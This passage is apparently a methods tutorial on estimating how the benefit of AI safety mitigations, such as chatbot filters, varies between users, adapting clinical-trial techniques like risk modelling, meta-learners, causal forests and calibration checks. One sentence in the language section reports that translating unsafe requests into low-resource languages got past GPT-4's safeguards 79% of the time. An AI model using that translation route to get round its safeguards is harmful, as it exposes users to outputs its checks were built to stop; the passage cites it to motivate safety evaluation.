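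Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that cite the PATH statement and found 31 analyses that used risk modelling. In 23 of them, the researchers claimed that the benefit varied between patients. The variation was on the absolute scale alone in 13 of these, and the relative effect seemed to vary too in the other ten. Among those ten, the relative benefit was greatest for high-risk patients in five, limited to the middle of the range in three, and limited to the lowest-risk patients in two. A developer therefore can't safely guess the direction in advance. (Researchers who found nothing may have been less likely to publish, so ten in 31 is probably too high.)

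A single interaction with risk also forces every characteristic that raises risk to change the relative effect in the same direction. Hoogland and colleagues object to this because they see no biological reason for it, and there is no obvious reason with chatbots either. Heavy use and a history of talking about suicide might both raise a user's risk, but a suicide filter could work poorly in the heavy user's long conversations and very well for the user with that history. An analyst can avoid this restriction by modelling differences in the effect directly, including with machine learning, but this leads to much more overfitting.

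### When is risk modelling worth the effort?

Kent and colleagues recommend risk modelling mainly when the trial has found an overall effect, risk varies a lot and can be predicted from known factors, and the necessary information is routinely available. They consider it most valuable when the treatment has serious harms or burdens that nearly balance its benefits.

If a filter had no downsides for users, the developer would give it to everyone, and Ana's and Ben's estimates would affect only what the developer reports. But if the filter also blocks many harmless requests, a benefit of 0.23 per 1,000 might not be worth it for Ben.

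If a trial finds no overall effect, the panel advises against searching for a risk group in which the treatment works. Kent and colleagues cite a study of 18 such trials in which risk modelling produced nothing clinically useful. They make an exception for treatments that can cause the same harm they prevent, such as the clot-dissolving drug in the stroke trial described earlier. Some mitigations may also do this. For example, a chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide could protect some users and leave others more desperate.

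The panel could not agree on whether risk modelling is more useful when the outcome is rare. Risk tends to vary more between people when an outcome is rare, but an outcome that is rare in one trial may be more common in another population. This disagreement matters for AI because most of the harms that worry people are rare. Risk modelling is probably more useful for AI than in most of medicine, provided that users' risk is predictable.

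### An applied case: canagliflozin

Canagliflozin is a diabetes drug that also protects the kidneys. *Initiation of the SGLT2 inhibitor canagliflozin to prevent kidney and heart failure* (Tye, Jongs and colleagues, 2022) used data on 3,713 patients in a randomized trial. Over a median of 6.1 years, 144 of them developed serious kidney problems. The paper's risk model combined eight characteristics, including age, blood pressure and the amount of albumin (a protein) in the urine. Given one patient who developed kidney problems and one who did not, the model would assign the first a higher risk about 80% of the time.

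They then calculated each patient's risk with and without the drug. Only about 18% of patients had a five-year risk above 5%, so the absolute benefit varied widely. The relative effect did not clearly change with risk (P = 0.106), though a test based on 144 events could easily miss a change.

Next they compared choosing patients by blood sugar, which doctors often use to decide when to start such drugs, with choosing them by predicted risk. Treating the 2,809 patients above a common blood sugar threshold would prevent an estimated 33 kidney events, or 9.6 per 1,000 patients treated for five years. Treating the same number of patients with the highest predicted risk would prevent an estimated 57 events, or 16.6 per 1,000.

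The gap between 57 and 33 prevented events looks too large. If treating 2,809 patients prevents 57 events, treating all 3,713 must prevent at least 57, because the calculation assumes that the drug helps everyone. Choosing 2,809 patients at random would then prevent at least 43 on average, more than the 33 prevented by the blood sugar rule. Choosing them by urine albumin supposedly prevents only 20, which is even stranger because albumin was the strongest predictor in the model. The wide spread in absolute benefit is believable, but the comparison of strategies probably contains an error or a mismatch between methods, so the difference between 57 and 33 is doubtful. Tye and colleagues also acknowledge that they had not checked the model on patients outside the trial.

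Adding four biomarkers, such as signs of inflammation in the blood, raised the 80% figure only to 81%. It raised the events prevented from 57 to 60, a difference well within chance. This result is useful for deciding how much data to collect.

### What an AI service could use to predict risk

No AI developer appears to have published a risk model of this kind, so outsiders don't know how well past use predicts harmful outputs. If it predicts them poorly, the model will give every user roughly the average risk and add little.

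There are reasons to expect better than that. How much a user talks to the model is an obvious possible predictor of their risk, and the donated ChatGPT histories suggest that the topics they discuss should help too. Other possible predictors are the typical length of their conversations, past signs of distress or emotional reliance, harmful outputs they have already received, their age and language, and whether they have turned on voice or memory.

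Past harmful outputs may be the strongest predictor of a user's risk and also the most misleading, because a grader's false alarms can end up in the risk model. If a novelist's grim but harmless stories keep triggering the grader, the model would predict many more flags and might give the novelist the same 4.7% risk as Ana. The formula would then give an estimate of 26 harms prevented per 1,000 such users, when the filter prevents none. False alarms largely cancel when an analyst subtracts one arm's rate from the other's, but not when the analyst calculates a benefit from predicted risk. Human review of flagged outputs would help, as would measuring the actual difference between arms among users with many past flags.

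New users have no past messages from which to estimate their risk. Filling in typical values, as if the data were missing, would be a mistake because the messages never existed and new users may differ from established ones. A developer could instead fit a separate model for new users based on what it knows at sign-up, such as age and country. Most of them would then get similar estimates, close to the average for newcomers, which is appropriate given how little the developer knows about them. Alternatively, the developer could wait two weeks before assigning new users to an arm, but the trial would then miss any harm in those weeks and everyone who left during them.

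Users with a short history need shrinkage. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful across the whole service. A user who has received 20 responses, one of them harmful, has a personal rate of 5%, but that is mostly bad luck. A simple correction is

estimated rate = (harmful responses + k × average rate) ÷ (responses + k)

where k is larger if users differ less from one another. With k = 1,000, this user's estimated rate is 2 ÷ 1,020, or about 0.2%. Someone with ten harmful responses out of 2,000 gets 11 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.37%, because there is more evidence that the risk is real. Someone with no history gets the average of 0.1%.

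Even a long history can't reveal a crisis that hasn't begun, and updating the risk score during the trial could introduce post-treatment bias. A user who starts with a low score and loses a job or a partner in the second week will therefore still count as low-risk.

The data are also limited to users who agree to share them, as they were in OpenAI's July 2026 simulation. People may opt out because they discuss private matters, so a risk model built without their data could fit them badly. A developer should at least compare overall harm rates for the two groups, if its privacy terms allow it to count harms among people who opted out.

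A risk score can also be dangerous in itself. A list of users likely to receive bad advice about suicide is in effect a list of people who may be suicidal. Advertisers or insurers could misuse it, and a leak could seriously harm the people on it. European data protection law gives extra protection to health information, which may well include such a score even if the user never mentioned a diagnosis.

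Developers can reduce this danger by storing only the topic labels from an automated classifier, not the conversations. They can also delete individual scores after the analysis and publish results only for large groups. They should first test how well unintrusive signals, such as the number of messages, predict harm by themselves. In the canagliflozin study, researchers had to ask patients for separate consent to the biomarker research, and the biomarkers added almost nothing to what doctors already knew.

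## When should differences in the effect itself be modelled?

Risk modelling gives the same estimated benefit to any two users with the same baseline risk. These estimates are wrong if the mitigation works better for one user because of something unrelated to risk.

Suppose a developer trains a filter mostly on English text. (This example is invented, as are the others in this section without a source.) Eighty percent of users write in English and 20% in Portuguese, and both groups have a baseline risk of 10 per 1,000. The filter lowers the risk to 3 per 1,000 in English but only to 9 in Portuguese, so the true reductions are 7 and 1 per 1,000. A risk model would predict the average reduction, 5.8 per 1,000, for both groups. Adding an interaction between the filter and the risk score wouldn't help, because both groups have the same scores.

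A safety prompt, meaning a hidden instruction that the developer puts at the start of every conversation, might work well for the first few messages but lose its influence as the conversation grows. People who tend to have long conversations would then gain little from it, even if their risk is high. To study this, an analyst would need to know how long each user's conversations were before the trial, because the prompt could change how long people talk during it.

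The alternative is to estimate the conditional average effect directly from users' characteristics:

t(x) = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X = x]

E is the average over users whose characteristics X have the values x. A positive t(x) means less harm with the mitigation. Most of the papers below subtract the other way round, so their formulas appear here with the signs reversed. Medical statisticians call modelling t(x) "effect modelling".

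### Evidence that effects differ by language and topic

At least one set of experiments suggests that a safety measure can help in one language and do harm in another. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten AI agents and varied how many had instructions meant to keep them aligned. As more agents had the instructions, an index of unhealthy group behavior fell by about 1.8 standard deviations in English but rose by about 0.8 in Japanese. In a larger study of 16 languages, the instructions helped in eight and made no difference or did harm in the other eight.

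The Japanese result is weaker (P = 0.038) and depended on which AI model Fukui used, while the English benefit appeared in all three models. The agents were also talking to each other, so the index doesn't measure harmful outputs to real users. Still, a developer that tested these instructions only in English would have missed the problem. Fukui also cites an older test in which translating unsafe requests into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time.

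Changes to a model can also affect some topics and not others. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares a model's answers before and after a change. For each category of prompts, an AI model proposes a description of how the answers differ, and the tool tests that description on held-back prompts. In one set of 135 categories, the tool confirmed a difference in about 108 categories after a broad change, training on another model's reasoning. It confirmed a difference in about 41 categories after a narrower change, editing specific facts stored in the model. Neither change was a safety measure, but a narrow safety measure could easily affect topics just as unevenly.

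### Interactions and separate models

The simplest way to model the effect is to extend the logistic formula from the previous section. Instead of letting the effect depend on the risk score, the analyst lets it depend on particular characteristics:

logit p₁(x) = logit p₀(x) + b + b₁ × (writes in Portuguese) + b₂ × (usual conversation length)

In the language example, b is −1.21, b₁ is +1.10 and b₂ is zero. The Portuguese term cancels most of the filter's effect.

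Hoogland and colleagues point out that letting every characteristic interact with the mitigation is the same as fitting a separate risk model in each arm and subtracting one prediction from the other. An analyst can do that with any prediction method, including machine learning. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) call this the T-learner, with T for "two", in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*.

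Each model is fitted to predict harm in its own arm, so the difference between their predictions can be a poor estimate of the effect even when both models predict well. Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, gives an example in which the treatment has no effect on anyone, but the outcome depends on a characteristic in a complicated way. People at one end of the scale have a 90% chance of treatment, and people at the other end have a 10% chance. Each model smooths the curve too much or too little where it has few people, so subtracting one from the other produces effects that don't exist. Over 500 simulations, methods that estimate the difference directly had a squared bias 10 to 100 times smaller than subtracting the two models.

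Penalties that prevent overfitting can cause the same problem. Suppose people who use voice mode have a higher risk, the mitigation does nothing, and only 1% of users get the mitigation. The model fitted to the control arm will pick up the extra risk from voice mode, but in the small treated arm the penalty may remove it because there is too little data to support it. Subtracting the control model's predictions from the treated model's will then make the mitigation appear to protect voice users. *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Nie and Wager, 2017) warns that separate penalties can push the estimated effect away from zero in this way, especially when the arms differ in size.

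### The X-learner and the R-learner

Künzel and colleagues designed the X-learner for trials with very unequal arms. It has four steps:

1. Fit a risk model in each arm. Call the predicted risks μ₀(x) without the mitigation and μ₁(x) with it.
2. For each user with the mitigation, calculate μ₀(x) − Y, the predicted risk without it minus what happened. For each user without it, calculate Y − μ₁(x).
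3. In each arm, fit a model that predicts these differences from users' characteristics. This gives two estimates of t(x).
4. Average the two estimates, usually weighting the one from the control arm by the share of users who got the mitigation, and the other by the remaining share.

If 1% of users get the mitigation, the X-learner gives 99% of the weight to the estimate from the mitigation arm. This estimate compares the few treated users with a risk model that should be accurate because it is fitted to the much larger control arm. In an example from Künzel and colleagues, the true effect is the same for everyone, the control outcomes follow a curve with sudden jumps, and only ten people are treated. The T-learner fits a straight line to those ten people's outcomes and subtracts the jagged curve, so its estimated effect is jagged too. The X-learner first subtracts the curve from each of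 the ten outcomes, then fits a straight line to the differences, and that line is close to the true effect.

The R-learner, from Nie and Wager, starts from one prediction for everybody. Let m(x) be the risk of a user with characteristics x when we ignore which arm the user is in, let A be 1 for users with the mitigation and 0 for the rest, and let e be the probability of getting it. The method looks for the function t(x) that makes

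(e − A) × t(x)

as close as possible to Y − m(x), with a penalty if t(x) is too complicated.

Ana, the high-risk user from the previous section, shows why this works. Her risk was 4.7% without the filter and 2.1% with it. Half of the users in that trial got the filter, so m(x) is the average of the two, 3.4%. Users like her should be 1.3 points above m(x) without the filter and 1.3 points below with it. Doubling 1.3 gives her absolute reduction of 2.6 points, or 26 per 1,000.

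This method lets risk depend on users' characteristics in a complicated way while the effect stays simple. Nie and Wager prove, for one kind of regression, that the accuracy of the estimated effect depends mainly on how complicated the effect is, if the estimates of m(x) and e are reasonably good. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) shows that the method amounts to a weighted regression, so it needs no special software.

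The developer knows e, but it may differ between users. A company might give a new filter to half its American users and a tenth of its Brazilian ones, and the analysis then has to use each user's own probability. Nie and Wager describe an experiment on 1.9 million people in which the chance of getting a phone call urging them to vote varied from person to person. Without accounting for this variation, a call appeared to raise turnout by 4 percentage points, but the correct analysis showed that any effect was smaller than one point.

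### The doubly robust calculation

The doubly robust learner, or DR-learner, calculates a number for each user called a pseudo-outcome, and then fits a model that predicts this number from users' characteristics. That model is the estimate of t(x). Kennedy gives one formula for everyone, while *Bayesian X-Learner* (2026) writes it separately for each arm, which is easier to follow:

with the mitigation: μ₀(x) − μ₁(x) − (Y − μ₁(x)) ÷ e

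without it: μ₀(x) − μ₁(x) + (Y − μ₀(x)) ÷ (1 − e)

The first part, μ₀(x) − μ₁(x), is the reduction that the risk models predict. The rest corrects it using what happened to the user.

Suppose Ana was in the filter arm and received no harmful output. Cleo has the same characteristics but was in the control arm and received a harmful output. Half the users got the filter, so e is 0.5.

Ana: 0.047 − 0.021 − (0 − 0.021) ÷ 0.5 = 0.068

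Cleo: 0.047 − 0.021 + (1 − 0.047) ÷ 0.5 = 1.932

Neither number is a sensible guess at what the filter does for that person. Cleo's is impossible as an individual effect, because nobody can avoid more than one whole outcome. *WATCH* (2024), a guide for companies that run drug trials, describes pseudo-outcomes as a noisy version of the conditional effect. They are useful because the noise averages out. A user with this profile can have four values:

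| | No harmful output | At least one |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 0.068 | −1.932 |
| Without the filter | −0.068 | 1.932 |

In the filter arm, 97.9% of such users get the first value and 2.1% get the second, so the average is 0.026. The control arm gives the same average, which matches the true reduction of 26 per 1,000.

The method is called doubly robust because, as *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (2026) explains, it is unbiased if either the assignment probability or the risk models are right. In a randomized trial the probability is known, so even badly wrong risk models don't bias the result. Suppose the models wrongly predict a 1% risk for users like Ana in both arms. The average pseudo-outcome becomes −0.022 in the filter arm and 0.074 in the control arm, but the average over both arms is still 0.026. Good risk models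 still help because they reduce the noise. In Kennedy's simulations, the doubly robust estimates had almost 20 times less variance than estimates that used only the assignment probabilities.

When the arms are equal, the formulas simplify to 2 × (m(x) − Y) with the filter and 2 × (Y − m(x)) without it, where m(x) is the average of the two risks. The R-learner then fits exactly the same numbers, so the choice between the two methods hardly matters. It matters more when the arms are very unequal. If only 1% of users got the filter, a user like Ana who received a harmful output despite it would have a pseudo-outcome of about −98, and one such user could dominate the estimate for a small group.

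The risk models must not be fitted to the same users whose pseudo-outcomes they help to calculate. An overfitted model might predict Cleo's harmful output almost perfectly because it was fitted to her data, leaving almost no correction. The usual solution is sample splitting. The analyst divides the users into, say, five groups, fits the risk models on four of them, and calculates pseudo-outcomes for the fifth. Repeating this for each group, which is called cross-fitting, uses all the data. All of a user's messages have to stay in the same group, or information about that user will leak between groups. Pope and colleagues similarly keep answers to the same prompt in one group.

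### Causal trees and forests

The methods so far work with any prediction technique. A causal tree is a specific technique that divides users into groups with different effects. It tries many splits, such as English versus Portuguese or under 30 versus over 30, and picks the one that best separates the effects. It then splits each resulting group again, and so on. Within each final group, or leaf, the estimated effect is the harm rate without the mitigation minus the rate with it.

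Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, give a common rule for scoring a split:

share of users on one side × share on the other × (difference between the two effects)²

In the language example, splitting by language scores 0.8 × 0.2 × (7 − 1)² = 5.76. Suppose half the users have voice mode, and the effects are 6.3 per 1,000 with it and 5.3 without. Splitting by voice mode scores only 0.5 × 0.5 × (6.3 − 5.3)² = 0.25, so the tree would split by language.

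A single tree can change a lot if a few users in the data change, so a causal forest grows many trees, each on a random part of the data, and averages their estimates for each user. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, proved that such forests can give valid confidence intervals under certain conditions, and named A/B tests at technology firms as one use. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (2024) describes later versions that first subtract m(x) and e from the data, as the R-learner does.

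A tree algorithm compares many possible splits, so it tends to choose ones where the difference in effect is partly due to chance. If the same data are then used to estimate the effect in each leaf, the estimates include the same chance differences, which makes the effects look further apart than they are. An honest tree avoids this by using one part of the data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects.

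Honesty can reduce accuracy, since each part of the data is smaller. Hou and Fernández-Loría compared honest and ordinary forests on 7,500 benchmark datasets and found that an honest forest could need up to 27% more data to be equally accurate. The loss was greatest when effects varied a lot and the data were good enough to show this. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) also cites simulations resembling randomized trials in which ordinary forests did better. But honesty worked reasonably well when differences were small or hard to detect, as is probably normal for rare harms. It is also the safer choice if the developer plans to publish the effect for each leaf.

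Honest trees can still give very inaccurate estimates for small groups. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, studied the easiest case, a randomized trial in which the effect is the same for everyone. Even there, standard trees had a good chance of splitting off a tiny group at the edge of the data, and the estimate for that group could be badly wrong. Adding data reduced this error extremely slowly, with or without honesty. The average error over all users could still be small, so a developer could truthfully describe a tree as accurate even though its estimates for a few unusual users were nearly worthless. Requiring larger leaves reduces the noise but blurs real differences. The result is about single trees, and averaging many should help. But Cattaneo and colleagues note that the existing guarantees for forests assume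 balanced splits, which standard trees don't always make.

### Why rare harms are difficult

The invented trial in the previous section had 400,000 users, but only 1,440 of them received a harmful output. A flexible method can use only those 1,440 to learn how the filter's effect varies. *Policy Learning With Rare Outcomes* (Hatamyar and Kreif, 2023) explains that most observations contribute little information when the outcome is rare.

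In the lowest-risk quarter of that trial, the true reduction is 0.26 per 1,000. About 69% of leaves with 500 of these users in each arm would contain no harmed users, so their estimates would be zero. A leaf with one harmed user would give an estimate of 2 per 1,000 in one direction or the other, which is either roughly eight times too large or has the wrong sign. The pseudo-outcomes are also noisy, with a standard deviation about 14 times the true effect for users like Ana and about 150 times for low-risk users like Ben.

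Huge platforms have this problem too. *A nonparametric Bayesian analysis of heterogeneous treatment effects in digital experimentation* (2014) describes an eBay experiment that tested larger product images on more than 21 million users. The standard deviation of the outcome was about 1,000 times the estimated effect. If the arms were equal in size, the estimated effect was about 2.3 times its standard error, and an effect of the same size in a random tenth of the users would have been about 0.7 times its standard error. So even 21 million users might barely be enough to detect the average effect, let alone how it varies.

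Absolute effects also vary with baseline risk, so a causal forest may use its few useful splits just to identify high-risk users. One remedy is to model the effect on a relative scale. *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for General Responses* (2021) adapts the R-learner's approach to the natural parameter scale, which is the log odds for yes-or-no outcomes and the logarithm of the rate for counts. If the filter cuts everyone's odds by the same proportion, the effect on this scale is a single number, which the analyst can then convert to an absolute reduction for each user.

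A second remedy is a stronger penalty on differences in the effect than on differences in risk. For a language with few users, for instance, the analyst can pull its estimate toward the overall one:

estimate = overall effect + w × (language's own effect − overall effect)

w = V ÷ (V + S²)

where V is the variance of the true effects between languages, and S is the standard error of this language's own estimate. Suppose the overall effect is −0.84 on the log odds scale, an odds ratio of 0.43. One small language has an estimate of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.40, and the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.30. Then w is 0.09 ÷ 0.25 = 0.36, and the new estimate is −0.57, an odds ratio of 0.56. This is usually more accurate than the raw 0.90, but if the filter really does fail in that language, it partly hides the failure. The developer should report the raw result as well.

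Pooling can also increase the number of events. A developer could count several related harms together, or use data on a common mild harm to help estimate how the effect varies for a rare severe one. This makes sense only if the mitigation affects the harms similarly. In OpenAI's July 2026 simulation, disallowed sexual content rose while disallowed mental health responses fell, so a pooled count would have hidden the improvement. Platforms can also pool experiments. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes a system at Snap, which owns Snapchat, that learns from experiments covering hundreds of millions of users and can combine several of them. Snap uses it to choose advertisements, but a developer that tested ten similar filters could pool its results similarly.

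### Counts that are mostly zero

If the outcome is the number of harmful outputs per user, nearly everyone has zero and a few people have many. A two-part model separates the chance of any harm from the average number among users who have some:

average number = chance of any × average number if any

Suppose that without a filter, 5 in 1,000 users receive harmful outputs, with an average of four each. With the filter, 4 in 1,000 users receive them, with an average of two each. The filter prevents 12 harmful outputs per 1,000 users (20 − 8), but only one fewer user per 1,000 receives any.

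*Bayesian Causal Forests for Zero-Inflated Continuous Outcomes* (Souto, Wang and Shuryak, 2026) builds each part of the model from a Bayesian causal forest, which has one set of trees for risk and another, usually more strongly penalized, for the effect. The paper applies this to a randomized trial of the cancer drug panitumumab, with the number of days each patient spent with severe side effects as the outcome. About a quarter of patients had no such days. The drug added about ten days per patient, mainly by increasing the number of days among patients who had any rather than by giving side effects to more patients.

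That breakdown needs care because the treatment can change who has any side effects. Comparing only the people who have some therefore creates the same post-treatment problem as comparing only sensitive conversations. Souto and colleagues adjust for this using patients' recorded characteristics, but unrecorded ones could still distort the comparison. The total difference, ten days here, doesn't depend on that comparison. Their simulations also covered at most 1,000 people and outcomes with up to 85% zeros, while a trial of a safety filter might have 99.5% zeros or more.

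### Is effect modelling better than risk modelling?

Simulations can favor either approach, depending on how the researchers generate the data. This is why risk modelling did well in one of the earlier simulation studies and poorly in the other. Hoogland and colleagues point out that similar choices can favor one side in a comparison between regression and trees. Trees will tend to perform better if the data contain groups with sharp boundaries.

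Künzel and colleagues found no effect model that was best in every setting. For rare outcomes, Hatamyar and Kreif found that causal forests and a version of the DR-learner with normalized weights performed consistently well at choosing whom to treat. Bayesian additive regression trees did poorly, although earlier work had suggested they would suit rare outcomes. Simple treatment rules also worked better when based on the estimated conditional effects than on the raw doubly robust scores, presumably because the raw scores are noisy. Hatamyar and Kreif's simulations imitated observational data, so the ranking might differ in a randomized trial.

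Reanalyses of trials show that the choice of model can greatly affect estimates of benefit. *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects* describes two models of intensive blood pressure treatment fitted to the same trial. One used stepwise selection, which drops characteristics one at a time if they seem unimportant, and the other used a penalty. On a second trial, they predicted patients' risk about equally well, but the stepwise model was considerably worse at predicting absolute benefit. A model can therefore predict risk well and still estimate effects poorly. In another heart trial in the same review, patients' estimated benefits depended heavily on which of several reasonable models the researchers used.

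The review also reports simulations in which trials were usually too small to detect interactions with single characteristics but large enough to detect an interaction with predicted risk. In other simulations, very simple models were better for estimating the size of the benefit, while more complex models were better for ranking patients by benefit, particularly if the relative effect really varied. A developer that wants to tell users how many harms per 1,000 a filter prevents needs to estimate the size of the benefit, which is a reason to keep the model simple.

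For most safety trials, then, a risk model is the better starting point, with a few interactions added where there is a specific reason to expect the mitigation to work differently. For example, a filter trained mainly on English may work differently in other languages, and the effect of a safety prompt may depend on the length of a user's past conversations. The developer should choose these interactions before looking at the results, since Wager and Athey note that researchers who search through many groups can report only those with extreme effects. Causal forests and the DR-learner are more useful for finding unexpected differences, provided the trial has enough harmed users. If a forest finds a group that the filter seems to harm, the developer should treat the finding as a hypothesis to test on new data.

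## How can the estimates be checked, and how many users do they need?

A developer can check a predicted risk by waiting to see whether the harm occurs, but can't check a predicted effect this way, because nobody can observe the same user's outcome both with and without the mitigation. The developer has to group users with similar predicted effects, then compare outcomes between those who had the mitigation and those who didn't.

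Even a model that predicts risk well needs this check. *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect* (Maas, Kent and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a simulated trial of 3,600 patients.

### Comparing predicted and observed reductions

The check needs held-out users, whose data was not used to fit the model. Suppose a developer fits an effect model to the 400,000-user filter trial and then repeats the trial on 400,000 new users. The developer predicts each new user's reduction in harm using information from before the second trial, then sorts the users into quarters by that prediction. In each quarter, the developer subtracts the harm rate with the filter from the rate without it. Figures in this invented example are per 1,000 users, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

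| Predicted benefit | Predicted reduction | Harmed without filter | Harmed with filter | Observed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 (0.2 to 1.0) |
| Second quarter | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.4) |
| Third quarter | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 (1.0 to 2.2) |
| Highest quarter | 10.4 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 (6.8 to 9.2) |

The model gets the average right (2.8) and puts the quarters in the right order, but it exaggerates the differences between them, as overfitted models tend to do. It predicts that the filter slightly harms users in the lowest quarter, when the filter halves their risk. The developer can make the same table for a risk model by grouping users into quarters of predicted risk.

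The predictions miss the observed reductions by 1.2 per 1,000 on average. If the model had simply predicted 2.8 for everyone, the average miss would have been 2.6. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, combine the two numbers in a score, which here is

1 − (1.2 ÷ 2.6) = 0.54

A perfect model scores 1, and a negative score means that the model does worse than giving everyone the average.

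Economists call the observed reductions in the last column sorted group average effects. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, recommend reporting them together with a calibration slope:

slope = covariance of true and predicted effects ÷ variance of predicted effects

An analyst can estimate the slope by regression without seeing anyone's true effect. It is 1 if the predictions are perfect. It is 0 if they are pure noise or if the effect is the same for everyone. The four quarters above give a slope of roughly 0.68, which the developer can use to correct the predictions:

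corrected reduction = 2.8 + 0.68 × (predicted reduction − 2.8)

A user with a predicted reduction of −0.8 now gets 0.4, and one with 10.4 gets 8.0.

A developer that can't run a second trial can split the data from the first at random, fit the model on one half and check it on the other. The result depends on the split, and an analyst could keep trying splits until one looked good. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the process over many splits and report the median estimate and the median confidence limits. Combining 95% intervals this way guarantees only 90% coverage.

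They also suggest rearranging the group estimates so that they rise from the lowest group to the highest. That can make the estimates more precise if the model ranks people correctly, but it would hide any errors in the ranking. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) gives a variance formula that doesn't assume the groups are in the right order, so it seems better suited to checking the ranking.

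### Checking the ranking

Sometimes a developer mainly needs to know which users benefit most, for example when a mitigation is too costly to give to everyone. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, start by comparing the users at the top of a ranking with everyone:

TOC(u) = average reduction in the top share u of users − average reduction for all users

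TOC stands for "targeting operator characteristic". In the table, the TOC is 5.2 per 1,000 for the top quarter (8.0 − 2.8), 2.0 for the top half, 0.7 for the top three-quarters and 0 for everyone. A rank-weighted average treatment effect is a weighted average of TOC(u) over all shares u. The equally weighted version, called the AUTOC, is about 2.5 here if we treat everyone in a quarter as having the same effect. A useless ranking would give zero, so an analyst can test whether the result differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

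Another version, the Qini coefficient, multiplies TOC(u) by u, which gives less weight to small groups at the top of the ranking. In simulations by Yadlowsky and colleagues, the AUTOC was better at detecting variation when only about a tenth of people benefited, and the Qini coefficient was better when effects varied across most of the population. The AUTOC is therefore probably better for harms concentrated in a few users. Both measures use only the order of the predictions, so a model that overstated every benefit tenfold would get the same result. The developer still has to compare predicted and observed reductions to detect such errors.

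The measure uses only the ranking a model produces, so it can compare a risk model with an effect model. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried this on two trials of intensive blood pressure treatment, with 9,069 and 4,535 patients, fitting models on one trial and testing them on the other. None of the five rankings, whether based on risk or on effects, did significantly better than chance. They also found problems in some earlier analyses that had reported variation in treatment effects in these trials. However, the confidence intervals were wide, so real variation could have gone undetected.

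The result was different in a collection of advertising experiments, where the outcome was about as rare as many harmful outputs. In the test data, 0.31% of people assigned an ad became customers, compared with 0.21% of people not assigned one. With 320,000 people for fitting the models and another 320,000 for testing them, both kinds of ranking clearly beat chance. The effect model was not significantly better than the risk model at finding people who became customers because of the ads. For visits to the advertiser's site, a much more common outcome, the effect model's AUTOC was about 25% higher than the risk model's.

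### The c-for-benefit and its problems

Medical researchers often use another measure of ranking, the c-for-benefit. The analyst matches each user who had the mitigation with a similar user who didn't. A pair's observed benefit is 1 if only the user without the mitigation was harmed, −1 if only the user with it was harmed, and 0 otherwise. The c-for-benefit is the chance that, of two pairs with different observed benefits, the pair with the higher observed benefit also had the higher predicted benefit. A value of 0.5 means the predictions rank pairs no better than guessing would.

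Take three invented pairs:

| Pair | Predicted reduction per 1,000 | Observed benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 |
| C | 8 | −1 |

The model correctly ranks A above B and A above C, but it wrongly ranks C above B. The c-for-benefit is therefore two out of three, or 0.67.

The c-for-benefit can be lower for a perfect model than for guessing, as Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023) show in *Methodological concerns about “concordance-statistic for benefit” as a measure of discrimination*. In their hypothetical example, surgery helps 74% of patients with low-grade tumors and harms 25%, while it helps 68% of those with high-grade tumors and harms 14%. The average benefit is therefore 0.49 in the low-grade group and 0.54 in the high-grade group. A model that predicts exactly these averages has a c-for-benefit of 0.491, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

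The result can also depend on how the analyst matches people. When Xia and colleagues matched the same simulated populations by characteristics and then by predicted benefit, the two results usually differed by less than 0.05, but sometimes by as much as 0.25. If the measure is meant to describe individuals rather than matched pairs, it also depends on the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes, which researchers cannot determine from an ordinary trial.

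For rare harms, even a perfect model will often have a low c-for-benefit. In the first invented filter example, a fifth of users had a high-risk profile and an absolute benefit of 15 per 1,000, compared with 3.75 per 1,000 for everyone else. A model that predicted these effects exactly would have a c-for-benefit of only about 0.57. This is because high-risk users account for most of the pairs in which the filter seems to prevent a harm and also most of those in which it seems to cause one. The filter can seem to cause a harm because some users receive harmful outputs even with it.

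*Evaluating the influence of treatment-effect heterogeneity on discrimination* (Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues, 2026) reports three measures for 20 invented populations, assuming in each that the model's predictions equalled the true conditional effects. The c-for-benefit ranged from 0.54 to 0.98 and was highest when many people benefited greatly and many others were greatly harmed, which is unlikely with a safety filter. Another measure, the concentration of benefit, reached its maximum of 1 in one population where using the model to choose whom to treat was hardly better than choosing at random. A developer should not rely on either measure alone.

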